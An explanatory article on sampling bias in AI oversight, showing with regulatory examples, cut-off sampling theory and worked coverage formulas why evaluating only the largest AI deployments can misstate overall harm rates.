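# Sampling bias when AI systems are evaluated or monitored only at their largest deployments

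## Why oversight concentrates on the largest AI deployments

Sampling bias is the error that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the cases they want to describe. Oversight of artificial intelligence is prone to it because evaluators, auditors and regulators mostly look at the most widely used services and the biggest companies, and readers then apply the findings to AI systems in general. This is sometimes harmless, depending on how much use occurs in the systems nobody examined and whether those systems behave differently.

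A recent European decision shows how oversight comes to concentrate on the largest deployments. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and similar services. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, a figure that Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) discuss in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

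From January 2027 OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the service, which include illegal content and harm to elections and users' mental well-being. Independent auditors must check its compliance every year, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI must also open some of its data to researchers. Those vetted by the authorities can request data for studies of systemic risk, and others gain a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is using such access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

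The operator of a hypothetical chatbot with web search and 4 million EU users would have none of these duties. Some general duties apply at any size, such as providing a contact point for the authorities, and OpenAI was already subject to the general rules for search engines before the designation. But nobody would have to audit the smaller chatbot, and a researcher who suspected that it gave dangerous answers to suicidal users would have no right to its data under the DSA.

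The threshold is a sharp cutoff. Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, had reported about 46.6 million users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 41.3 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. Size is not always enough, however. ChatGPT search had passed 120 million users by late 2025, but the Commission designated it only after a debate over whether a chatbot is a search engine, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

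Even for ChatGPT, it's unclear how much of the service the new duties cover. The 159.1 million are people who used search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. They see a legal argument for including ordinary chat in the risk assessment, but consider the question open.

### Four ways that size decides what outsiders see

Here, a *deployment* is an AI system that a particular operator has put to use for particular users. One model may run in thousands of deployments. Legal thresholds are one reason outsiders see the large deployments and miss the rest. Other reasons are evaluators' choice of what to test, developers' studies of their own logs, and news coverage.

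The laws don't all use the same measure of size, and one hardly uses size as a criterion. The table lists the triggers in the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, California's SB 53 as signed in 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, top tier | 45 million average monthly EU users | Risk assessments, yearly audits, data for regulators and researchers |
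| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations | Reports of serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, at any scale | Reports of serious incidents, to national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Reports of critical safety incidents, to the state |
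| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Development of frontier models | Reports of safety incidents, to the state |

Training operations measure how much computing went into a model, not how many people use it. A company could train a very large model that hardly anyone uses, but more commonly a small operator builds a service on another company's very large model. Article 55 places its duty on the model's provider, so an incident involving a small clinic's chatbot reaches the AI Office by this route only if the provider hears of it, and the provider often won't. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier finding that developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and pass the information on.

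Article 73 is the exception in the table because it applies according to what a system does, so it covers even a recruitment tool with a few dozen clients. That ought to make it the best source on smaller deployments, at least for the uses on the high-risk list. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports trigger individual investigations in different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. The two American laws are narrower. By the same account, they cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting, which leaves most of the world's deployments outside any such scheme.

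Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, and governments have sought it from the companies at the frontier. In the United States, the main government tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These brought the total to five developers, as CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used.

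The list has been under pressure to grow, though mainly by adding more large companies, and none of the developments described here brings in a small operator. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was urging Meta in June to sign an agreement too. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment that included independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developers have since agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December. CAISI now has a longer name and the acronym CAISSI, and *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) describes a request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

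Testers can also evaluate models from companies that haven't signed agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions that CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models and run them without the developer's servers, so evaluators don't need permission to test them. Access therefore can't fully explain why oversight concentrates on the largest deployments. Thousands of open-weight models are available, and evaluators with limited staff pick the prominent ones. This is sensible for national security questions, since new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, but it means that 40 evaluations can cover models from only a few developers.

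Developers' studies of their own logs are richer because they draw on what people actually typed, but they cover only one company's users. Anthropic's Clio, for example, is a tool that finds patterns in conversations with the company's Claude models while protecting users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Clio's developers that its results "may not generalize to other AI systems", whose capabilities, applications and users may differ considerably. A company needs a lot of traffic and some available engineers before such a study is worthwhile. With open-weight models, there may be no central log to study because each operator runs its own copy.

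Mengesha and colleagues note that databases based on press reports favour acute, dramatic events reported in English.

The best overview of monitoring practice is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three CAISI workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems as "nascent". Workshop participants complained of missing standards and weak incentives to report incidents. One pointed out that employers often don't know which AI services staff use on personal devices. Some named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to find instead of where the answer is likely to be. These are experts' impressions, recorded in the organisers' notes. They suggest that people who monitor AI for a living know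 they have a blind spot, but they don't show how large it is.

### What a cut-off sample is

Official statisticians have worked with samples like this for decades, mostly in surveys of businesses, and call the method *cut-off sampling*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as sampling that excludes all units on one side of a threshold. *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* gives this definition and a broader one, in which the statistician deliberately gives some set of units no chance of selection. For AI, a cut-off sample includes only deployments above some size. The deployments below that size, or otherwise out of view, are the *excluded group*.

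The comparison with a statistical office is slightly loose, because the office picks one threshold and writes it down, whereas the sample of AI systems that outsiders see results from many separate decisions, some about users and others about computing power or fame. But here too, whole classes of deployment have little or no chance of entering the data.

Examining only the largest deployments is different from having a small sample. Statistics Poland's *Terms used in official statistics* defines a small sample as a *random* sample with too few units for the usual large-sample approximations to work well. Suppose a country has 5,000 AI deployments and an evaluator can examine 50. If the evaluator draws them at random, each deployment has an inclusion probability (its chance of entering the data) of 1 in 100. If the evaluator takes the 50 largest, their inclusion probability is 1 and that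 of the other 4,950 is 0.

Both samples contain 50 deployments, but their errors differ. The random sample may, by chance, include too many bad systems or too few. The typical size of that error can be calculated, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a sample four times as large has about half the error. The evaluator of the 50 largest deployments can also gather more data, say by reading a billion conversations instead of a million, but this only makes the results for those 50 more precise and provides no information about the other 4,950.

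Bonnéry, Breidt and Coquet (2012), in *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection*, worked out the general version of this. Let $y$ be the outcome of interest, for instance a deployment's rate of harmful answers, and let $f(y)$ be its distribution across all deployments. Let $m(y)$ be the chance that a deployment with outcome $y$ gets into the sample. Under fairly weak conditions, as the population and the sample grow, the distribution in the sample settles on

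$$f_s(y) = \frac{m(y)\,f(y)}{\int m(u)\,f(u)\,du}.$$

If $m$ is the same for every $y$, it cancels, and the sample converges on the true distribution. If harmful deployments tend to be small, $m(y)$ falls as $y$ rises, so the sample converges on a distribution that understates harm, and collecting more data does not correct the error.

Under the formula, a size threshold does no damage if harm is unrelated to size, because selecting by size then leaves $m(y)$ flat. Haziza, Chauvet and Deville (2008) point out in *A Note on Sampling and Estimation in the Presence of Cut-Off Sampling* that simple estimates can be strongly biased if the excluded units differ from the population under study. A cut-off sample may well give the right answer, but you can't tell from the sample alone whether it has.

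### The case for sampling only the largest

Statistical agencies know about this problem and use cut-off samples anyway. Their reasons are good ones, and most of them apply to AI.

The main reason is that a few large deployments may account for nearly all AI use, as a few large firms account for nearly all of the output in many industries. Leaving out the small firms in such an industry barely changes the measured total. *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation* (Elisson and Elvers, 2001) cites Canada's monthly survey of manufacturing, which leaves out the establishments that make up the bottom 2% of estimated shipments in each province. Even if the survey were badly wrong about them, the error in the national total would be small. Similarly, an AI service with 159.1 million monthly users has about 40 times the audience of one with 4 million, so an auditor who wants to cover as many people as possible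 should start with the larger one.

How far this argument holds depends on the industry, as figures from Elisson and Elvers, who worked at Statistics Sweden, show. Their agency's survey of mining and manufacturing already left out firms with fewer than 10 employees, and its staff were considering raising the threshold to 20. Among the firms still in the survey, those with 10 to 19 employees brought in about 0.5% of turnover in motor vehicles and about 1% in pulp and paper, but 14% in fabricated metal products and 20% in leather. The higher threshold would therefore have made little difference in motor vehicles but would have been reckless in leather. There is no reason to expect AI to be more uniform. A few giants may dominate general-purpose chatbots, as in car manufacturing, while small deployments may account for a larger share of AI tools for schools or law firms, as small firms do in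 leather.

Another reason is that large firms are better recorded. Statisticians draw random samples from a *frame*, a list of everything in the population, and lists of small firms are poor because these firms open, close and reorganise quickly and the register takes time to update. In Sweden, a new single-location firm normally appeared in the register with zero employees until May of the following year, so a survey with a minimum of 10 employees usually missed firms in their first year. Larger firms also tend to answer surveys more often, although Elisson and Elvers caution that this is partly because agencies follow up with them more.

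AI is a close parallel. Large services publish user counts, employ compliance staff and keep logs, while nobody has a full list of the small ones. But as the Swedish lag hints, a size threshold excludes new services as well as small ones, and new AI services can grow very fast. ChatGPT search went from 11.2 million EU users to 41.3 million in about five months, according to The Decoder, while staying below the DSA's threshold. Even the published counts are only rough guides. OpenAI reports 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026 on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, and adds that nobody should rely on the number for anything other than DSA compliance.

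Limited budgets are another reason oversight concentrates on the largest deployments. An agency with a fixed budget can survey firms above a size cutoff more thoroughly if it ignores the rest, which reduces random error for those firms. Auditing an AI service also has large fixed costs, because the auditor has to learn how the system works, agree on access and build tests for it. Auditing a service with 10,000 users may not cost much less than auditing one with 100 million, which makes the smaller audit far more expensive per user.

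Small firms also benefit from being left out, because filling in forms takes time. In *Determination of the threshold in cutoff sampling using response burden*, Polanec, Smith and Bavdaž (2022) describe the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the survey reaches some minimum *coverage*, meaning the share of the total that falls inside the sample. They propose explicitly weighing the burden on respondents when setting the threshold. A yearly independent audit is a much heavier burden than a statistical questionnaire, and a start-up with six employees might have to close under a burden that OpenAI can absorb.

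Regulators have one more reason, which has little to do with estimation. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen justified the extra scrutiny as being "in line with their large impact on our citizens and society", in a statement that Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) quotes. That is an argument about where to spend effort, and it can be right even if the resulting data are a poor guide to AI in general. (Whether size is the best trigger for legal duties is a separate question.)

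So the practice is defensible, but Elisson and Elvers remark that some may consider it "a dirty method", and they worry mainly about unstated assumptions. An agency that ignores small firms when it estimates a total assumes that their contribution is negligible, and one that ignores them when it estimates growth assumes that they grow at the same rate as large firms. Both assumptions turn up in AI oversight. Anyone who adds up the harms at the five biggest chatbots and calls the result the harm from chatbots is treating the harm from smaller ones as negligible. If harm rates fall at those five, concluding that chatbots in general are getting safer assumes that rates are falling similarly at the rest.

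Statistical offices that survey only larger firms can estimate what they leave out. Elisson and Elvers could work out what a higher threshold would omit in Sweden because the country has a business register and its tax authority collects turnover figures from firms that are never surveyed. The Canadian statisticians could say that they were leaving out 2% of shipments. AI has no such register and no equivalent of the tax return, so someone who studies only the largest deployments usually can't tell whether the rest account for 2% of use or 40%.

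## Define the quantity and measure how much use the sample covers

A regulator who asks how harmful AI chatbots are could want any of at least four numbers, and a sample of the largest deployments estimates some of them much better than others. The differences are easy to calculate in an invented market of 1,000 chatbots that together hold a billion conversations a month. For simplicity, all the chatbots in a size class have the same rate of harmful conversations.

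| Size class | Chatbots | Conversations a month | Harms per million conversations | Harms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 800 million | 20 | 16,000 |
| Middling | 95 | 150 million | 60 | 9,000 |
| Small | 900 | 50 million | 200 | 10,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 35 | 35,000 |

The *per-use rate* is the number of harmful events divided by total use. In the illustration, 35,000 harms in a billion conversations is a rate of 35 per million. This is the risk in a conversation picked at random, so each chatbot counts in proportion to how much it is used. It is the right measure of how safe the public's use of chatbots is overall.

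The *per-deployment rate* is the average of the chatbots' own harm rates, with each chatbot counting once:

$$\frac{5\times 20+95\times 60+900\times 200}{1{,}000}=185.8$$

That is about 186 per million, more than five times the per-use rate calculated from the same table. It describes operators more than conversations. A regulator checking whether the typical operator takes enough care should use this number, because 900 of the 1,000 operators are small. A newspaper reader who mistook it for the chance of being harmed in a conversation would be badly misled.

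Total harm is the number of harms, 35,000 a month, which matters to a health service planning for the people affected. The worst case can mean the highest harm rate, which is 200 per million at the small chatbots, or the most harm at any single chatbot, which occurs at the large ones. The large chatbots average 3,200 harms a month each, compared with about 11 at a small one.

Now suppose an auditor examines the five large chatbots and treats them as the whole market.

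| Quantity | Whole market | Five largest only |
|---|---|---|
| Per-use rate | 35 per million | 20 per million |
| Per-deployment rate | 186 per million | 20 per million |
| Total harm | 35,000 a month | 16,000 a month |
| Highest harm rate | 200 per million | 20 per million |
| Most harm from one chatbot | 3,200 a month | 3,200 a month |

The auditor gets only the last row right, so someone looking for the single service that harms the most people should start with the largest, which is roughly what the DSA does. The auditor could apply the sample's rate of 20 per million to all one billion conversations, but that gives only 20,000 harms. This estimate is too low because the sample contains no data on the small chatbots, which account for 5% of the conversations and 29% of the harm.

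### How the error depends on coverage

A short formula gives the size of the error in the per-use rate. Let $c$ be coverage, here the share of all conversations that fall inside the sample. Let $r_{in}$ be the harm rate inside the sample and $r_{out}$ the rate in the excluded group. The true rate $R$ is the average of the two, weighted by use:

$$R = c\,r_{in} + (1-c)\,r_{out}.$$

Subtracting the sample's rate from both sides leaves

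$$R - r_{in} = (1-c)(r_{out}-r_{in}).$$

So the error is the share of use that the sample misses, multiplied by the difference in harm rates between the missed use and the sampled use. In the invented market, the five large chatbots have 80% of the conversations, so $c$ is 0.8. The other 995 chatbots have 19,000 harms in 200 million conversations, or 95 per million. The error is therefore $0.2\times(95-20)=15$ per million, which is the difference between the sample's rate of 20 and the whole market's rate of 35.

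The formula also shows why high coverage isn't always enough. If the auditor adds the 95 middling chatbots, coverage rises to 95%. The sample's rate is then 25,000 harms in 950 million conversations, or about 26 per million, which is still a quarter below the true rate because the remaining 5% of use has a harm rate more than seven times the sample's.

Business surveys are better protected against this because statistical offices usually define minimum coverage in terms of the key variables they measure, as Polanec and colleagues note. If a survey of turnover covers 95% of turnover, the excluded firms account for at most 5% of it. An AI auditor sets the threshold by use but wants to measure harm, so the excluded 5% of use could account for 29% of harm.

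The error is zero when the sample covers all use, or when the excluded group has the same overall harm rate as the sample, even if individual deployments in that group differ. If the middling chatbots had 10 harms per million and the small ones 50, the excluded group's average would be 20, and the five largest would give the correct per-use rate by luck, but not the correct per-deployment rate, which would be 46. The error can also be negative, meaning that the sample overstates the harm from AI in general. This happens if the largest deployments are the most harmful, perhaps because criminals prefer the most capable systems.

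The formula does not include the number of conversations the auditor reads. If the auditor reads a million conversations drawn at random from the five large chatbots, about 20 will be harmful, and the 95% confidence interval will be 11 to 29 per million. Reading 100 million narrows the interval to between 19 and 21, but both intervals exclude the true rate of 35.

The measure of coverage also has to match the quantity being estimated. For the per-deployment rate, the same formula holds if $c$ is the share of chatbots and $r_{out}$ is the average of the excluded chatbots' own rates. The five large chatbots handle 80% of conversations but are only 0.5% of chatbots, so the sample covers almost no operators, and the error in the per-deployment rate is about 166 per million.

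The sample supplies only one of the three numbers on the right-hand side, $r_{in}$. The excluded group's rate is the hardest to get, and sometimes an evaluator can only put bounds on it. Coverage is also difficult to measure in practice, even though it requires data only on how much people use AI, not on what goes wrong.

### Coverage by model and coverage by application

An evaluation's coverage can vary greatly depending on whether one counts models or applications, because many small applications run on a few developers' models. A company that offers a tutoring chatbot, for example, usually rents a model from a large developer or downloads an open-weight one, then adds its own instructions and filters and serves its own users.

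Several sources show this concentration, at least among open-weight models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that connects users with many model providers. Of the 16 groups of models they compared, the top five received 87.4% of the requests. They warn that these are not global market shares. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 privately run AI servers in 130 countries and found the same three model families at the top however it weighted the count. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) looked at applications on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Three models each appeared in at least 1,000 applications, while at least half of the models appeared in just one.

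Suppose every chatbot in the invented market runs on a model from one of the five companies behind the large chatbots. An evaluator who tests those five model families could then report 100% coverage by model. Coverage by application would still be 80% of use, or 0.5% of chatbots, and the harm rates would still range from 20 to 200 per million.

Whether coverage by model is good enough depends on how much the operator adds or changes. The model is close to the right unit for testing whether it contains instructions for making a weapon. How often users come to harm also depends on the operator's filters and on who uses the service, so the application is the right unit for measuring it.

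Two operators that offer the same model under the same name may still provide different services. Li and colleagues propose treating each provider's version as a separate "service object" that can also change over time. Of the 29 providers in their sample, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Providers differed in speed, reliability and the amount of text the model could take in. They can also add different safety software or compress the model to save memory. Li and colleagues didn't compare the quality or safety of the answers, so their study is evidence that the services differ, but not that their harm rates do.

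Operators of open-weight models can switch off any external filters and remove the model's own safeguards through further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable these safeguards. A test of the original model covers none of these versions, even though download statistics may list them under the same family.

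Developers of closed models hold the data that would link those models to applications, but they disclose little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score was about 41. Use after release was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The index's questions cover the amount of use, the five largest outside products that run on the model, and the number of monthly users of the developer's own five largest products. A company could answer all of these without naming its thousands of smaller customers, but those names aren't needed to estimate coverage. If a developer published the total number of tokens (word fragments) that its model processed and the number that its five largest products accounted for, readers could calculate the share that came from everything else.

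### What to count as use

Before collecting data on coverage, an evaluator should choose a unit that matches the denominator of the harm rate. If the rate is harms per conversation, coverage should be a share of conversations. Using a share of users or tokens instead can change the answer considerably. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average request on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models, contained about 6,000 tokens of input, while requests about programming routinely contained more than 20,000. A coding assistant that receives as many requests as an average service could therefore look three times as large when measured in tokens.

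The best denominator is *exposure*, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. For dangerous answers to suicidal users, that means conversations with suicidal users, so requests to fix code don't count. If many people in distress turn to small companion apps, a sample could cover 80% of all conversations but only half of those with suicidal users.

Published totals rarely fit together well enough to calculate coverage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure of 1.2 billion consumer users gained in three years. The first figure covers weekly users and the second covers everyone who has taken up AI, so dividing the first by the second, which gives 58%, doesn't measure the leading systems' share of users. Many people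 also use several services, so shares of users can add up to more than 100%.

### Where the data on coverage come from

Web browsing records are one place to start, because they cover many services and don't depend on any AI company's cooperation. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used data from Comscore, which offers a large panel of American households incentives to let it record their browsing. Its records for 2021 to 2024 contain everything a household browsed on a given machine, including visits to AI sites.

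The record leaves out anything that happens on other machines, such as a phone or an employer's laptop. It also leaves out AI inside other products. If a bank's website has a chatbot, the record shows only a visit to the bank. These gaps probably make the famous chatbots look more dominant than they are, because a visit to ChatGPT's website is easy to recognise as AI use and a conversation with the bank's assistant isn't. The record also shows visits rather than conversations, so someone who opens a site and leaves may count as much as someone who stays for an hour.

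Surveys can cover all of this use if people know they are using AI, remember it and are willing to admit it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* cites evidence that people may underreport their use because they fear disapproval. Students are an obvious example, and much of the research on them relies on their own accounts. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) cites a Swedish survey of 5,894 students but instead uses logs from an AI assistant at a distance-learning university with 77,543 students. The logs are more exact than students' memories, but they cover only that assistant. If a student also asks ChatGPT for help with the same essay, the logs miss it, while a survey could pick up the use of both tools.

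Surveys can also measure the combined share of small services without measuring any one of them well. Suppose a survey in the invented market asks 2,000 randomly chosen people which chatbot they last used, and that everyone uses chatbots equally often. About 100 people would name a small one. That is far too few to compare 900 small chatbots, but enough to estimate their combined share of use at between about 4% and 6%, which is all that measuring coverage requires. The estimate depends on people answering accurately, though, and someone who used a small company's chatbot may well report using ChatGPT because the two look alike.

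Routing platforms such as OpenRouter record use directly. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, far more than any survey or browsing panel could capture. They found that open-weight models had grown to about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025. Among open-weight models, the share of small ones (which they define as under 15 billion parameters) was falling.

They note that the total use of small models may have grown even while its share on OpenRouter fell. Small models are the ones people most often run on their own computers, so much of their use is "invisible to any centralized API provider", meaning any company that serves models over the internet. The data also leave out companies' internal systems, other business use, and people who talk to ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the platform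 elsewhere as "a representative lens" on large-scale use. A model's share of OpenRouter's tokens is good evidence about OpenRouter's customers but weak evidence about anyone else.

Download counts include some of what routing platforms miss, and their results are very different. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads. Which developer leads also depends on the source. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, far more than DeepSeek's, but on OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models processed about two and a half times as many tokens as Qwen's in the year to November 2025.

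Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, whether it comes from a person or a program. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test may download the same small model every night and never show its answers to anyone. Lambert and Brand point out that such repeated downloads especially inflate the numbers for small models. Hugging Face's count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, and use of copies that cloud companies keep themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, but it could have far more or far fewer than 3 million users.

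*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a download only if the model is less than a year old, because models from before 2023 had suspiciously many downloads. This filter removes automated traffic, but it also removes real use of older models, and Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones appeared. *Economies of Open Intelligence* still calls filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of the adoption of open models. Lambert and Brand also defend them, because all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads. The correlation supports comparisons between developers or countries, but it doesn't help much with coverage, because two measures can rise and fall together while one is ten times too high.

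Scans of the internet can find some of the servers on which people run models themselves. Most of the studies look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, and their counts vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 servers on one day in September 2025. About half appeared to be decoys set up by security researchers to attract attackers, and removing these left about 10,600. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days of scanning. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, found a similar gap using other sources, with nearly 20,000 servers in a search engine for internet-connected devices and 152,137 over 362 days.

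The length of the scan explains much of the difference. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once, and a home server whose internet address changes may be counted several times. A daily count is therefore better for estimating how many servers are running, and a yearly count for estimating how many have ever been exposed. But scan length can't explain all of the difference. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) found 155,423 Ollama servers as of a single date in April 2025, using a search engine whose index may include servers that had already gone offline.

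Hou and colleagues also searched for 14 other programs and found 320,102 servers in all, so a scan for Ollama alone would have missed about half. Some of the rest may not be AI services, since one of the programs was FastAPI, a general tool for building web services.

All these scans find only servers that are open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the scans miss anyone who installs it and changes nothing. A server count also doesn't measure use, because one server may belong to a hobbyist who has forgotten about it and another to a company with thousands of customers. The scans show that self-hosted AI runs on at least tens of thousands of servers, but they can't show its share of conversations.

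None of these sources can supply a single trustworthy figure for coverage of all AI use. An evaluator can do better with a narrower claim, such as a share of the conversations that adults in one country have with chatbots on company servers, explicitly excluding self-hosted systems. It also helps to put the full range of plausible coverage values into the formula. If the auditor in the invented market knew both harm rates but knew only that coverage was between 60% and 90%, the error would be between 7.5 and 30 per million, and the true rate between 27.5 and 50 per million.

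### Coverage of use is not coverage of harm

Even a perfect measure of coverage would describe only use. The share of all harm that occurs inside the sample is

$$\frac{c\,r_{in}}{R},$$

which in the invented market is $0.8\times 20/35$, or 46%. An auditor who examines four-fifths of the conversations sees less than half of the harm. The two shares are equal only if the sample's harm rate is the same as the whole market's.

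For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the share of use that a sample covers probably differs greatly from the share of harm it covers. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. An auditor could examine the most popular commercial image generators, cover most of the images that people make with AI, and still miss most of this harm. People who make these images have good reason to avoid services that keep logs and check requests. When large services tighten their filters, some of these users may move to systems that nobody monitors, and the harm rate in the sample would then fall by more than the total harm.

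Other harms may be concentrated in large deployments. A fraudster who wants the most convincing text may prefer a leading model, and a design flaw in a popular chatbot could affect millions of people at once. The share of harm that a sample covers depends on how harm rates differ between large and small deployments, and evaluators can't calculate it by looking up total harm. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

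## Check whether harm rates differ in smaller deployments

A sample of the largest deployments gives the wrong per-use harm rate, by the error formula, only if the excluded deployments have a different rate. Small deployments could plausibly have higher or lower rates, and the direction may depend on the type of harm.

### Why the rates might differ

Staffing is the most obvious reason to expect more harm at small operators. A company with hundreds of millions of users can pay people to read complaints and test new versions, while a company with five employees may have nobody doing either. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four providers of companion chatbots to explain how they protected children, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. These chatbots act as a user's friend, partner or favourite fictional character.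 Two of the four providers, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated safety staff or moderators, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026). eSafety also found that most of the four services failed to refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services.

Chub AI told the regulator that it had since blocked access from Australia, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A small service would lose less by leaving a country than ChatGPT would, so pressure to report may lead some of the worst-staffed operators to withdraw, which would leave regulators with less data on them.

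Small operators may also keep no logs, in which case nobody learns of a dangerous answer until a user complains. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone can run an open-weight model without external safeguards or central monitoring.

Some users also move to smaller services when large ones refuse their requests, as makers of abuse images may do. Similarly, Aubakirova and colleagues suspect that role-play is popular on open-weight models partly because content filters constrain these models less, but this is their interpretation of the traffic, since they couldn't see the text of the requests. Some small products are also aimed at lonely or distressed people, for whom a bad answer can do more damage.

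Other features of small deployments should reduce harm. Many small deployments do one narrow job. A chatbot that books appointments for a veterinary practice rarely has a conversation in which it could do serious damage. The operator may also know the users. A firm that gives an AI tool to its 40 accountants knows they are all adults, and it can train them to use it.

Supervision also reduces harm. If a lawyer reads every AI draft before it goes to a client, the model can make as many mistakes as a public chatbot and still cause less harm, so a test of only the model's answers would overstate the harm. Small deployments also attract fewer attackers, because a trick for getting past ChatGPT's safeguards is useful to many more people than one that works on the vet's chatbot. I wouldn't rely much on this if the vet's chatbot runs on a popular model, since the same trick may work on both chatbots.

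### Rare failures and the number of conversations

Large services can have far more failures than small ones at the same rate. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in ten million conversations at every service. The expected number of failures is then 100 in a billion conversations and 0.1 in a million. In the invented market, each large chatbot would have about 16 failures a month. A small chatbot, with about 56,000 conversations a month, would average one failure every 15 years.

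Studying large services therefore reveals rare failures that no small service could reveal alone, which is especially useful where smaller deployments run on the same models.

Seeing no failures at a small service is also weak evidence of safety. If failures occur independently at the example's rate of 1 per 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing none in a million is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. An evaluator who sees none can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate.

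It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate a small chatbot's failure rate. A small chatbot that happens to have one failure this month has an observed rate of 18 per million, or 180 times its true rate. About five of the 900 small chatbots would have a failure each month, and a journalist who came across one of them would understandably think it was unusually dangerous. Pooling the small chatbots avoids both mistakes. Together they would have about 60 failures a year, enough to estimate the group's rate to within about 25%.

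### What people use different services for

If harm depends on what people use AI for, differences in use are an early sign that harm rates may differ. The most striking difference in the published data is in role-play, where the user and the AI act out characters or a story. It made up 0.4% of messages on ChatGPT and about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. The ratio between these figures means very little because one study counted messages and the other counted tokens.

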